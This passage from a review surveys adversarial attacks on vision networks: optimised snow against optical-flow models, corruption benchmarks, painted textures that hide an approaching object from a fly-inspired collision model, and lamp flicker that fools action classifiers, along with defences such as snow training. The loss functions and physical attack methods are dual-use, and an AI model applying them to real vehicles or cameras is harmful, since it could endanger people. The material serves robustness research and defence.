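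Finally, the program blends the flake's colour into the image. A change of variables, like the one in PCFA, keeps colour and opacity within their valid ranges. The same renderer makes rain, red sparks and fog. The fog consists of 60 large, faint clouds.

### The loss and the parameters that matter

The optimiser minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{AEE}(f_{\text{attacked}}, f_{\text{target}}) + \sum_{t=1,2} \frac{\alpha_t}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\lVert \delta_t^{\,j} \rVert^2}{d_t^{\,j}},$$

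where AEE is the average endpoint error, $N$ the number of particles and $d_t^{\,j}$ the distance to particle $j$ in frame $t$. The target is zero motion. The second term keeps flakes near their random starting positions, and Schmalfuss and colleagues set both its weights $\alpha_t$ to 1,000. Dividing by distance gives far-off flakes more freedom, because their movements look smaller. This compensates only in part. A flake ten times as far away has to move ten times as far to cover the same stretch of the image, which makes the squared offset 100 times as large and the penalty still ten times as large.

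To test which parameters matter, the researchers rendered 3,000 grey particles into 115 Sintel frame pairs and optimised different parameters. The table gives the robustness scores in pixels, and higher scores mean more harm.

| Network | Random particles | Positions optimised | Colour and opacity optimised | All optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.23 | 14.08 | 14.06 | 14.23 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.68 | 15.87 | 16.71 | 16.01 |
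| SpyNet | 4.42 | 7.71 | 8.94 | 7.78 |
| RAFT | 3.80 | 8.27 | 7.39 | 8.32 |
| GMA | 3.77 | 9.42 | 8.99 | 9.50 |
| FlowFormer | 2.56 | 5.49 | 5.84 | 5.71 |

RAFT and GMA are more sensitive to the particles' positions, while Robust FlowNetC, SpyNet and FlowFormer are more sensitive to their colour and opacity. FlowNet2 is equally sensitive to both. On every network, changing a particle's starting position did more harm than changing its position after it had moved, as one would expect, since changing the starting position affects both frames.

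The last column shows that on three networks, adjusting everything did less harm than adjusting only colour and opacity. This is probably because the joint attack's steps were too small. Its learning rate was 0.00001, compared with 0.001 for colour and opacity alone. The optimiser, Adam, changes each variable by roughly the learning rate per step, so in 750 steps the joint attack could change a mid-grey particle by only about one grey level. It was in effect an attack on positions, and its scores are almost the same as those for positions alone. The main snow attack used the same small learning rate, so a better-tuned version could probably do more harm.

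### Accurate networks cope better with snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues then compared optimised snow with PCFA on the whole Sintel training set. The table lists the robustness scores beside those for random snow.

| Network | Random snow | Optimised snow | PCFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
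| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

PCFA moved FlowFormer's flow by 14.68 pixels, the largest shift of any network, while snow moved it by only 7.10, the smallest. FlowNet2 shows the opposite pattern, as snow moved its flow farther (16.83 pixels) than PCFA did (11.77). The two attacks don't change the image equally, because PCFA was limited to 0.5% of the colour range and the snow had no such limit, but this doesn't affect how the networks rank under each attack.

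Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute the reversal to how detailed each method's flow is. RAFT and FlowFormer detect individual flakes, which appear in their output as small discs with their own motion, so much of the background keeps its correct motion. FlowNet2, SpyNet and Robust FlowNetC produce coarser flow and spread the flakes' motion over the surrounding area.

The ranking reverses mainly because the less accurate networks handle any snow badly, even before the flakes are optimised. Random snow alone accounts for 71% of FlowNet2's score under attack and 46% of FlowFormer's. Arranging the flakes then adds between 3.2 and 6.0 pixels to every network's score, and the size of the increase has no clear link to the network's accuracy.

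Robust FlowNetC is among the most vulnerable networks under both attacks, even though it resists striped patches. Its receptive field is about as wide as RAFT's, so width can't explain why RAFT is less vulnerable to snow.

Optimised rain and sparks had effects similar to those of snow, but optimised fog did not. It moved the flow by at most 3.37 pixels on the 115 frame pairs, while random fog moved it by 3.24 to 5.87 pixels on the full training set. The two results come from different sets of frames, but they provide no evidence that optimising fog makes it more harmful.

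The ranking also depends on the video. When Schmalfuss and colleagues added random snow to real KITTI frames, the older networks again did worst, but FlowFormer's flow changed more than RAFT's, by 4.21 pixels compared with 3.08.

### Training on random snow

As a remedy, Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained RAFT with random snow added to none, half or all of the frames from Sintel's final pass. They did not optimise the flakes, so training needed no repeated attacks and took little computation. The table gives errors on frames without added weather, then robustness scores.

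| Training frames with snow | Error, Sintel clean pass | Error, Sintel final pass | KITTI Fl-all (%) | Random snow | Optimised snow | Optimised rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.642 | 3.167 | 5.65 | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 |
| half | 1.589 | 3.155 | 5.54 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 |
| all | 1.551 | 3.384 | 5.69 | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 |

Training with snow in half the frames reduced the shift under attack from 9.93 to 3.76 pixels without reducing accuracy on any of the three tests. The small gains in accuracy may be chance variation between training runs. Even so, this is a much better trade-off than adversarial training against pixel-level attacks, which made RAFT less accurate.

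Snow training gave some protection against other particles, rain and sparks, which the network had not seen in training, but it did not help against random fog, which moved the flow by about 3.5 pixels with or without it. An optimiser can still find harmful arrangements, which raise the retrained network's score from 0.91 pixels in random snow to 3.76. Schmalfuss and colleagues did not test whether snow training helps against PCFA.

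### What a worst case is good for

Schmalfuss and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can arrange real snow, but someone who can edit a video could insert the flakes. A viewer would probably take them for normal snowfall, though the researchers judged this by eye and didn't test it on viewers. The editor would also need the scene's depth. Optimising snow for Sintel's test set can take several days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which rules out live video.

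Developers can use the attack as a stress test. Random snow tests a network's average behaviour and moves RAFT's flow by 5.03 pixels, while optimised snow of the same density and appearance can move it by 10.32 pixels. The test does not measure how often such a snowfall would occur, and 3,000 flakes are very unlikely to fall into a harmful arrangement by chance. It is most useful for comparing networks and for checking whether a remedy such as snow training works beyond the average case.

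### RobustSpring

Most image damage that real cameras face is not optimised to mislead a model. *RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) applies 20 corruptions of this kind to the 2,000 test frames of Spring, the detailed animated film. They cover colour changes, blur, noise, loss of image quality (such as heavy JPEG compression) and weather. Each has a single strength, chosen so that a corrupted frame has a structural similarity of about 0.7 to the original, where 1 means identical. For noise the value is about 0.2, because structural similarity is more sensitive to noise than to blur.

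How a corruption changes between frames depends on its physical cause. Snow and rain come from an extended version of the renderer in *Distracting Downpour*, and their particles follow paths through many frames and both stereo views. Frost and spatter change smoothly, like dirt on one lens. Brightness, contrast and saturation change equally in every frame, while noise is new in each one.

Oei and colleagues measured the robustness score without an attacker, as the average endpoint error between the flow on clean frames and the flow on corrupted frames. The table gives some of their results in pixels.

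| Network | Error on clean frames | Average score, 20 corruptions | Median score | Snow | Rain | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 2.96 | 1.20 | 8.54 | 16.73 | 1.49 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 2.98 | 1.92 | 3.60 | 8.60 | 4.70 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 3.62 | 1.71 | 4.69 | 19.99 | 5.70 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 3.77 | 2.14 | 7.92 | 11.13 | 6.56 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 4.03 | 1.39 | 5.30 | 33.00 | 2.81 |
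| SpyNet | 4.16 | 4.29 | 2.82 | 12.08 | 18.20 | 2.22 |
| RAFT | 1.48 | 5.64 | 2.60 | 7.16 | 42.41 | 7.43 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 7.01 | 1.47 | 39.79 | 63.71 | 1.33 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 7.25 | 2.77 | 39.73 | 40.18 | 2.79 |

Weather does the most harm and colour changes do little, so the averages depend heavily on a few corruptions. FlowNet2 ranks eighth of nine by average but third by median, because rain and snow alone account for 74% of its average.

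SEA-RAFT ranks first on both measures, but its lead may partly come from training on the film. Oei and colleagues write that they used no network fine-tuned on Spring, but their table of trained versions lists a Spring version for SEA-RAFT.

Falling snow really moves, so a network that correctly follows the flakes does worse on this score than one that ignores them. To measure this effect, Oei and colleagues excluded every pixel altered by rain, about 90% of the image, and the scores changed by at most 5%. For snow, which alters about 60% of the pixels, the scores fell by at most 25%. Most of the score therefore comes from errors in the estimated background motion.

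They also consider this result consistent with the 2023 explanation that accurate networks keep their errors close to the particles, but it only partly supports that explanation. If a network's errors stayed on the flakes, leaving out those pixels should have cut its score sharply, and this did not happen for any network. Accurate networks still spread the flakes' motion to other pixels, though apparently less far than less accurate networks do.

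Weather is still difficult for newer designs. Chanda and Kumar (2026), in *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow*, built a network on features from two large pretrained image models and entered it in a 2026 challenge based on Spring and RobustSpring. Brightness changes shifted its flow estimates by 0.31 pixels, snow by 8.94 and rain by 13.03.

### Corrupted video from real cameras

*Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) corrupts real footage instead of a rendered film. Its benchmark consists of KITTI-FC, with 80 KITTI frame pairs, and GoPro-FC, with five first-person videos sampled at 10 and 30 frames per second. The latest version, which includes a comparison with RobustSpring, has 24 corruptions at five strengths. Seven explicitly disturb the consistency between frames: overexposure or underexposure of one frame, snow, blur from moving objects, two forms of video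 compression and transmission errors.

Unlike RobustSpring, Yi and colleagues draw the snowflakes separately for each frame, so a flake in the first has no counterpart in the second. As a control, they placed an identical layer of snow at the same position in both frames, which did far more harm. At the lowest strength, it moved RAFT's flow by 21.46 pixels, against 5.16 for separate flakes. At the highest, it moved the flow by 26.20 pixels, against 13.35. They suggest that a fixed layer keeps hiding the same parts of the image. The perfect match between frames may also matter, since it could lead the network to estimate no motion. By contrast, overexposing both frames at the highest strength moved the flow by 3.40 pixels, less than the 6.90 from overexposing only one.

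KITTI includes ground-truth flow, so Yi and colleagues could also measure how much each corruption reduced accuracy. Snow changed RAFT's flow estimates by 12.2 pixels on average and raised their error by 9.7 pixels. Most of the change was therefore a loss of accuracy, which makes the objection to the robustness score less serious on this footage.

Yi and colleagues' rankings differ from RobustSpring's. Among 14 networks trained without KITTI, SAMFlow-B, which uses features from an image-segmentation model, came first and SKFlow second. RAFT was seventh, GMA eighth, SEA-RAFT tenth and FlowFormer twelfth. RobustSpring's average ranking puts SEA-RAFT and FlowFormer ahead of GMA and RAFT. The two teams used different training data, and Yi and colleagues divide each score by RAFT's score for the same corruption, which stops rain or snow from dominating the total. Someone choosing a network should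 therefore compare results on the corruptions they expect in use instead of the overall rank.

The most worrying result for vehicles is that fine-tuning on clean footage can make a network more vulnerable to snow. When Yi and colleagues trained the networks further on 120 uncorrupted KITTI pairs, SEA-RAFT's error on clean frames fell from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels, but the shift caused by snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6. RAFT's shift rose from 12.2 to 35.2 and GMA's from 12.0 to 51.1, while DPFlow's fell slightly, from 11.9 to 11.1. A carmaker that adapts a network to its own cameras with clear-weather footage could make it much worse in snow without noticing. Adding random snow to that footage, as Schmalfuss and colleagues did with Sintel, would be an obvious precaution.

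### Do random corruptions predict attacks?

A network's performance under random corruption can predict how badly it will do under an attack of the same kind. On Sintel, the six networks rank in the same order under random and optimised snow, except that RAFT and SpyNet swap places. Random noise and PCFA also have similar effects. Of the five networks tested with both, FlowNet2 and SpyNet are the least affected by each, GMA is in the middle, and RAFT and FlowFormer are the most affected. Oei and colleagues' explanation is that accurate networks have to process fine detail, and noise-like attacks exploit this.

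A network's robustness to one kind of change does not reliably predict its robustness to another. FlowNet2 is one of the two worst networks in RobustSpring's snow, but the PCFA attack affects it less than it affects RAFT, GMA or FlowFormer. An average over 20 corruptions is therefore weak evidence about how a network will handle a given attack, since most of the corruptions have nothing in common with that attack.

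Tests with random perturbations also underestimate the damage. Optimised snow moved the flow 1.4 to 2.4 times as far as random snow, and the gap is much wider for pixel-level changes. RobustSpring's Gaussian noise, which has a standard deviation of 11.5% of the colour range, moved FlowFormer's flow by 6.56 pixels. PCFA moved FlowFormer's flow by 14.68 pixels while changing Sintel frames by only 0.5% on average.

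## Surface textures that hide an approaching object

People can paint patterns on objects they own. A pattern moves with its object and grows in the image as the object approaches. This growth is one of the cues a single camera can use to estimate how soon the object will arrive. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) searched for surface patterns that make an object on a collision course look as if it will miss. Their main target was a computer model of the fly's visual system, which they compared with convolutional networks and RAFT.

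### Time to contact

An object of width $S$ at distance $Z$ has an image of width $s = fS/Z$, where $f$ is the camera's focal length. If the object approaches at a steady speed, the time until it reaches the camera is

$$\tau = \frac{Z}{-\dot Z} = \frac{s}{\dot s},$$

where the dots mark rates of change. Badki, Gallo and colleagues (2021), in *Binary TTC*, derive this for a flat object that faces the camera. The formula needs only the size of the image and its rate of growth, so a camera can estimate the time without knowing how large, how far away or how fast the object is.

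For example, an object that is 40 pixels wide and grows by 1 pixel per frame is 40 frames from reaching the camera, or 1.3 seconds at 30 frames per second. Its left and right edges each move outward by half a pixel per frame. If an attack hides a quarter of a pixel of that motion at each edge, the measured growth falls to half a pixel per frame and the estimated time to contact doubles to 2.7 seconds. If it hides the full half pixel at each edge, the object appears not to be approaching.

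The formula gives the time until the object reaches the plane of the camera, but the object may cross that plane well to one side of the camera. To predict a collision, a program also needs the direction of travel. If the camera doesn't turn, an object heading straight for it grows while staying at nearly the same place in the image, whereas one that will miss drifts across the image. Turning the camera also shifts the image, and Boretti, Bich and colleagues (2026) show in *MobileNeTTT* that even a modest rotation can badly distort the estimated time.

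### A fly's wiring and a collision task

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues built the fly model from a map of real synapses (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). It has 45,669 neurons and about 1.5 million connections. They kept the wiring fixed and trained the 734 remaining parameters to estimate optical flow on Sintel. They trained it without recordings from flies, yet its activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. The model's main motion detectors are the T4 cells, which respond to moving bright edges, and the T5 cells, which respond to moving dark ones.

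Garcia-Duran and colleagues call the model FlyNet. No single trained version produced correct responses in every type of T4 and T5 cell, so they took the best version and replaced one cell type's parameters with those from the second-best version. They then rendered spheres and cubes that fly for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, either toward the camera or toward a point beside it. The surfaces were black, white, chequered, wavy or random. FlyNet receives each frame as brightness values at 721 points.

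A small additional network, the decoder, estimates the probability of a hit from the activity of the T4 and T5 cells at one instant. Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained it on 6,000 flights without changing FlyNet, and trained similar decoders on the internal features of the other networks.

### Optimising the paint

The renderer is differentiable, so an attacker can calculate how each of the texture's 128 × 128 brightness values affects the decoder's output. The attack starts from a texture $X_{\text{init}}$ on an object that will hit the camera, and minimises

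$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(X, \text{miss}) + \lambda\,\lVert X - X_{\text{init}}\rVert_2.$$

The first term is small when the decoder predicts a miss with high confidence. The second term, weighted by $\lambda = 0.02$, keeps the texture close to the original.

Like the snowflakes in *Distracting Downpour*, the texture exists in the three-dimensional scene. The renderer enlarges it as the object approaches, so the pattern stays consistent from frame to frame and the attacker can't redraw it for each one. However, Garcia-Duran and colleagues optimised the texture separately for each flight, so the attacker knows the flight path in advance.

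### An illusion that reverses motion

If a pattern moves in small steps and its light and dark areas swap at each step, it often appears to move backwards. This illusion, called reverse-phi, affects both humans and insects. Leonhardt, Meier and colleagues (2017), in *Neural mechanisms underlying sensitivity to reverse-phi motion in the fly*, showed moving stripes to flies walking on a ball. The flies turned with ordinary stripes but against stripes that swapped light and dark, though the illusion could disappear at high speeds.

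Stripes show how the reversal can arise. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) points out that swapping black and white has the same effect as shifting the stripes by half a period. Suppose the stripes repeat every 8 pixels and move 2 pixels to the right. Swapping the colors as they move adds another 4 pixels, for a total of 6 pixels to the right, which looks the same as 2 pixels to the left.

A simple motion detector makes the same mistake. Hassenstein and Reichardt proposed it in 1956 to explain how a weevil sees movement. It delays the signal from one point, multiplies it by the current signal from a neighbouring point, repeats this with the two points exchanged, and subtracts the second product from the first. To measure expansion, Garcia-Duran and colleagues average the result over time and over many pairs of points:

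$$g(\tau) = \big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t) - C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle.$$

In this Hassenstein-Reichardt correlation, $C$ is the brightness at a point minus the average over the whole view, $i$ is the inner point of a pair, $j$ is the outer one, and $\tau$ is now the delay. A positive value indicates expansion and a negative one contraction.

If a bright spot with $C = 1$ moves from $i$ to $j$ during the delay, on a background where $C = 0$, the first product is 1 and the second is 0, so $g = 1$. If the spot's contrast inverts on the way, it arrives with $C = -1$, so $g = -1$ and the detector registers contraction although the spot moved outward.

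FlyNet is also susceptible. Garcia-Duran and colleagues gave approaching objects textures from the decoder's training set and inverted the objects' contrast at regular intervals. The predicted probability of a hit fell sharply at each inversion and recovered between inversions. A second decoder, trained to read out the object's position and velocity, made its largest errors at the same moments.

### Is the texture merely unfamiliar?

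Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested whether optimised textures fool FlyNet only because they look unlike anything in the training set. For each harmful texture, they searched for the nearest one that restored the correct answer. The restored textures were as far from the training textures as the harmful ones, yet the predicted probability of a hit recovered.

The search directly rewarded that recovery, so it is more informative that the position and velocity estimates, which the search did not optimise, also improved. This rules out distance from the training textures, measured pixel by pixel, as the cause. However, two textures can be equally distant by that measure without being equally unusual as inputs for the network.

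The evidence from cell activity is weaker. On a scale where 0 is the T4 and T5 response to the original texture and 1 is the response to the reverse-phi illusion, the harmful textures, which fool FlyNet, scored 0.20, and the restored textures, which it classifies correctly, scored 0.15. The difference is statistically significant, but the restored textures still shift the activity three-quarters as far toward the illusion response as the harmful ones do.

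### Fooling FlyNet without using it

Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimised textures without using the network, choosing ones that minimised $g$ at a delay of 80 milliseconds, which can be calculated from the rendered input alone. FlyNet's average predicted probability of a hit fell to about 0.3 with these textures but stayed above 0.8 with textures that maximised $g$. Changing this one input statistic is therefore enough to cause the failure, which is much better evidence for a shared mechanism than the similarity in cell activity.

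A fixed texture on an approaching object can produce the correlation of a shrinking one, possibly because of the effect that makes wheels in films appear to turn backwards. If stripes with a period of 8 pixels move 6 pixels outward during the delay, they appear to have moved 2 pixels inward. Repeating patterns also create false matches in FlowNetC, though by a different calculation.

The result comes from a single, partly reassembled version of the fly model. Dhawan tested all 50 versions that Lappalainen and colleagues released and found large differences. When the stripes repeated every 30 degrees of the visual field, reverse-phi reversed the estimated direction in 46 versions at 99 degrees per second, but in only 25 at 66 degrees per second. Convolutional networks trained on the same task also showed the reversal at some speeds, so it isn't unique to the fly's wiring.

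Dhawan's attacks on moving stripes fit the correlation explanation. Reversing the fly model's direction estimate took an optimised perturbation of 21% to 27% of the stripes' contrast, while random noise of the same size failed in all 660 attempts. Adding stripes that moved the other way also worked, but took about twice the amplitude. Dhawan considers this consistent with the optimised perturbation concentrating opposing motion where the model is most sensitive.

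### Accuracy under attack

Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared the networks using projected gradient descent on textures that started black. The table shows the share of frames that each decoder correctly labelled as a hit, averaged over a range of perturbation sizes. Higher values mean more robust networks. Without an attack, accuracy was above 90%.

| Network | Limit on total change | Limit on largest change |
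|---|---|---|
| FlyNet | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Fly model with learned wiring | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| Learned wiring, pruned to FlyNet's number of connections | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Convolutional network, 2 frames | 0.385 | 0.592 |
| Convolutional network, 5 frames | 0.320 | 0.584 |
| Convolutional network, 10 frames | 0.448 | 0.605 |
| RAFT, 1 update | 0.625 | 0.674 |
| RAFT, 6 updates | 0.657 | 0.703 |
| RAFT, 12 updates | 0.766 | 0.793 |
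| RAFT with FlyNet's 721-point input, 12 updates | 0.524 | 0.632 |

Random noise on the texture barely affected FlyNet, whose average accuracy was 0.989. But the optimised patterns are not faint. A separate search looked for the smallest change that made FlyNet wrong in at least 80% of frames, and the successful textures had a root-mean-square change of about 13% of the brightness range.

The fly's exact wiring does not seem to add robustness, since both versions with learned wiring did better. FlyNet is much more efficient than RAFT, needing 0.186 billion arithmetic operations for a 100-frame clip, while RAFT with 12 updates needs 27,402 billion. This efficiency comes from having few connections, since the pruned network with learned wiring needs just as few operations.

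Transfer results from Garcia-Duran and colleagues cast some doubt on their conclusion that more updates make RAFT more robust to attackers who have its weights. Under the limit on the largest change, textures made on other networks reduced the accuracy of RAFT with 12 updates to 0.741, while textures made on that network itself reduced it only to 0.793. An attacker with RAFT's weights could have used the textures from other networks, so the direct attack must have missed stronger ones. Part of the apparent robustness may come from the extra updates making the gradients harder to use. In an attack that needs no gradients, RAFT scored 0.803 with 12 updates and 0.784 with one, a difference within the margin of error.

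RAFT also loses much of its lead over FlyNet when both receive the same coarse input. Garcia-Duran and colleagues trained this version of RAFT only on Sintel, and the number of updates made no consistent difference.

Textures made to attack other networks were generally less effective against the pruned network than textures made to attack it directly. Its accuracy was 0.749 with the former and 0.675 with the latter. In Dhawan's tests, perturbations just large enough to fool one version of the fly model fooled another only 15% of the time. Perturbations of a fixed, mostly larger size fooled another version 61% of the time.

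Giving the convolutional network more frames helped it handle ordinary disturbances such as flicker, shaking and noise. It helped little against optimised textures, which appear in every frame, and the network did slightly worse with five frames than with two.

### From rendered spheres to real objects

Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested only simulated greyscale spheres and cubes, with one trained network of each type. They also trained the decoders themselves, so a texture may exploit weaknesses in the decoder as well as in the network that feeds it. RAFT's decoder takes internal features as input rather than the flow field that a vehicle would use. The decoders process each instant separately, while a real warning system could also use its detection of an approaching object from a moment earlier.

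Evidence from a different task suggests that optimised textures can still work after manufacture. In *Tex3D*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked models that control robot arms from camera images and instructions in everyday language. They optimised textures over whole sequences of movements, giving more weight to critical moments such as the grasp, and 3D-printed the objects. A real arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with these objects, compared with 49.8% to 56.6% with flat patches trained for varied viewing conditions. These models choose actions directly from images and don't estimate motion, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a painted object would hide its approach.

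Some newer robots rely less on image growth. Boretti and colleagues estimate distance with a small neural network and divide it by the robot's speed. Jagnandan, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *Time-to-Collision Based Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Using Pretrained Vision Models for Robots*, tried to align successive depth maps with RAFT but found this unreliable even without an attacker. They instead tracked individual points and used a pretrained model to estimate each point's depth. Their system detected 20 of 22 obstacles at least once, but recognised only 38% of the frames in which a collision was less than a second away. A robot could compare a depth-based estimate with one based on image growth and slow down when they disagree, so an attacker would need a single texture that fools both.

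## Flickering light against action recognition and motion detection

Unlike a painted texture, which changes in the image only when its object or the camera moves, a lamp can change the brightness of everything in view with every frame. An attack can therefore consist entirely of changes in brightness over time. Most research on temporal patterns concerns video classifiers, networks that take a short clip and label the action in it, such as juggling or ironing.

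### Live video with an unknown starting point

A classifier that monitors a live stream cuts it into clips. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2018) attacks C3D, a network that takes 16 frames at a time. An attacker may know the clip length but can't know where each clip begins, so a given frame could be the 3rd in its clip or the 12th.

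Li and colleagues computed perturbations for the same frame at different positions in a clip and measured how similar they were. The average similarity ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, where 1 means identical, so a perturbation made for one position is largely wrong for another.

A live attack also has to be universal, and it should affect only one activity, since a system that suddenly mislabels everything would attract attention. Li and colleagues trained a generator network to produce a 16-frame pattern $p$ that meets all these requirements. In simplified form, it minimises

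$$\sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1 - Q(x + p_o)\big) \;+\; \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q(x + p_o)\Big],$$

where $Q$ is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label, $T$ contains clips of the targeted activity and $S$ contains all other clips. The first term rewards errors on the target, the second rewards correct labels elsewhere, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. The pattern $p_o$ is $p$ shifted by $o$ frames, with the frames that fall off the end moved to the front. The attacker plays the pattern in an endless loop, so any 16 consecutive frames contain one of these shifted versions. If all 16 versions work, the starting point no longer matters.

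The table gives the share of target clips that C3D misclassified, averaged over all starting points. UCF-101 contains YouTube clips of 101 activities, and Jester contains clips of 27 hand gestures. The perturbation changed each colour value by at most 10 grey levels.

| Targeted activity | Pattern trained for one starting point (%) | Pattern trained for all starting points (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | 68.26 | 84 |
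| Sliding hand right (Jester) | 52.42 | 85.14 |
| Shaking hands (Jester) | 57.78 | 79.03 |

The improved pattern exceeded 80% for two of the three activities and came close for the third. C3D still labelled 87.52% of the other UCF-101 clips correctly during the lipstick attack, compared with 96.1% of all clips without an attack. Under a universal perturbation trained without the second term, C3D misclassified the lipstick clips about as often but labelled only 45.2% of the others correctly.

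Li and colleagues also added one identical image to all 16 frames. This worked about as well as the changing pattern on the lipstick clips. On the clips of shaking hands, the misclassification rate fell to 70.92%, and only 54.83% of the other gestures kept their correct labels, so the attack was not very stealthy. They suggest that C3D can recognise many UCF-101 activities from objects and surroundings, whereas hand gestures depend on motion.

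These attacks require the network's weights and the ability to alter the video stream, but an attacker who uses a lamp doesn't need access to the stream.

### One colour offset per frame

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2020) limits the perturbation to what a coloured lamp might produce. The attack adds the same amounts of red, green and blue to every pixel in a frame, and these amounts can change from frame to frame. The main target was I3D, a common action classifier that took 90 frames of 224 × 224 pixels in these tests. The attacker therefore controls 3 × 90 = 270 numbers, compared with 90 × 224 × 224 × 3, or about 13.5 million, for a perturbation that can change every pixel independently.

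Pony and colleagues wanted the flicker to be hard to notice as well as effective, so they minimised

$$\lambda\,(\beta_1 D_1 + \beta_2 D_2) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ell_n .$$

The loss $\ell_n$ for each video falls to zero once some wrong label is more probable than the correct one by a set margin. From then on, only the first part matters, and the optimiser makes the flicker less visible. With $\delta$ for the sequence of offsets and $T$ for the number of frames, the two regularisers are

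$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\lVert \delta \rVert^2, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial t} \right\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 \delta}{\partial t^2} \right\rVert^2 .$$

$D_1$ penalises thickness, the size of the offsets. $D_2$ penalises roughness, both the change from one frame to the next and sudden reversals of that change. For example, the offsets 0, 2, 4, 6 and 0, 2, 0, 2 both change by 2 at each step, but only the alternating sequence reverses. The second part of $D_2$ therefore penalises it heavily and is zero for the rising sequence, ignoring the jump back to the start.

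Minimising the flicker's thickness (its average offset) conflicts with minimising its roughness (its average change between frames). For one juggling video, minimising only thickness gave a thickness of 2.97% of the brightness range and a roughness of 4.84%. Minimising only roughness gave 7.45% and 2.20% respectively. Pony and colleagues judged the thicker, smoother flicker less noticeable.

The table shows their results on I3D, with thickness and roughness again as average percentages of the range. The fooling rate is the share of videos that the attack caused the network to misclassify.

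| Flicker made for | Fooling rate (%) | Thickness (%) | Roughness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| one video | 100 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| one class of action | 90.2 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| any video | 93.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 |
| any video, without synchronisation | 83.1 | 18.0 | 14.0 |

For a known video, an average offset of about 2.6 grey levels out of 255 was enough to fool the model. A universal flicker needed about 40, which anyone would see. So that the flicker didn't have to be synchronised with the video, Pony and colleagues shifted the sequence by a random number of frames at each training step, much as Li and colleagues had done. This lowered the attack's success rate by about 10 percentage points.

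Flicker this strong might confuse a classifier even without optimisation, so Pony and colleagues also tested random versions. The next table gives fooling rates when no offset could exceed 20% of the range. The shuffled version puts the optimised offsets in random order across frames and colours, while the random extremes version jumps between the sequence's lowest and highest values.

| Network | Optimised for this network (%) | Best sequence from another network (%) | Shuffled offsets (%) | Random extremes (%) |
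|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 93.0 | not tested | 42.0 | 48.0 |
| R(2+1)D | 79.0 | 58.5 | 39.0 | 42.0 |
| R3D | 90.3 | 74.6 | 57.6 | 54.6 |
| MC3 | 77.1 | 60.7 | 47.1 | 44.0 |

About half of the universal attack's success therefore comes from strong flicker of any kind. Much of the rest depends on the order of the offsets, since shuffling them cuts the fooling rate on I3D from 93.0% to 42.0% without changing their sizes. Sequences from another network beat the best random flicker by 14 to 17 points, which is evidence of transfer, but only among three closely related 18-layer networks. A fainter universal flicker, with offsets of at most 5%, fooled I3D on only 26.2% of videos.

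### The test with a real lamp

Pony and colleagues then played the flicker through a colour-changing bulb in a room where someone performed actions in front of a camera. They set the bulb to about half brightness so that it could get brighter or dimmer, and smoothed the flicker because a bulb can't change instantly.

To tailor the flicker to a scene, they first recorded the action without it and optimised the sequence on that recording. The sequence still worked when the person stood elsewhere and wore different clothes. In one example, I3D labelled ironing as drawing while the attack was on. The wrong label appeared only after a delay, because I3D needs a clip of 90 frames, which takes 3.6 seconds to record at the camera's 25 frames per second. The universal version required no recording but was plainly visible.

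Pony and colleagues published videos of successful attacks but no success rate, as Ranjan and colleagues had done with their printed patch. Two effects could make the rate lower than in the digital test. A lamp brightens pale, nearby surfaces more than dark or distant ones, so it can't add a uniform offset. Many cameras also read the image row by row, so a light that changes during the readout produces stripes. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026) describes other attacks that use these stripes, and introduces one that uses pulsed light to corrupt the pictures from cameras that merge several exposures. Image processing inside the camera could therefore make a flicker designed for a classifier less effective, or give the attacker another weakness to exploit.

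Adversarial attacks can become less effective when carried out physically. In a recent test, the printed and refilmed texture from *Across Viewpoints and Time* fooled V-JEPA 2, a large video model from Meta, in 28.2% of cases on action recognition and 32.1% on action anticipation.

### Shuffling the frames

Shuffling a video's frames might stop an attack that depends on their order. In *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that classifiers mostly don't need the order themselves, which makes shuffling more practical as a defence. They took 1,900 videos that four networks all classified correctly and replaced every frame of each video with copies of a single frame. The networks still classified 62% to 69% of these motionless videos correctly. A single frame can be enough to suggest the action;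 for example, someone on a horse in front of a stable is probably riding it. Shuffling the frames reduced accuracy less than removing the motion did.

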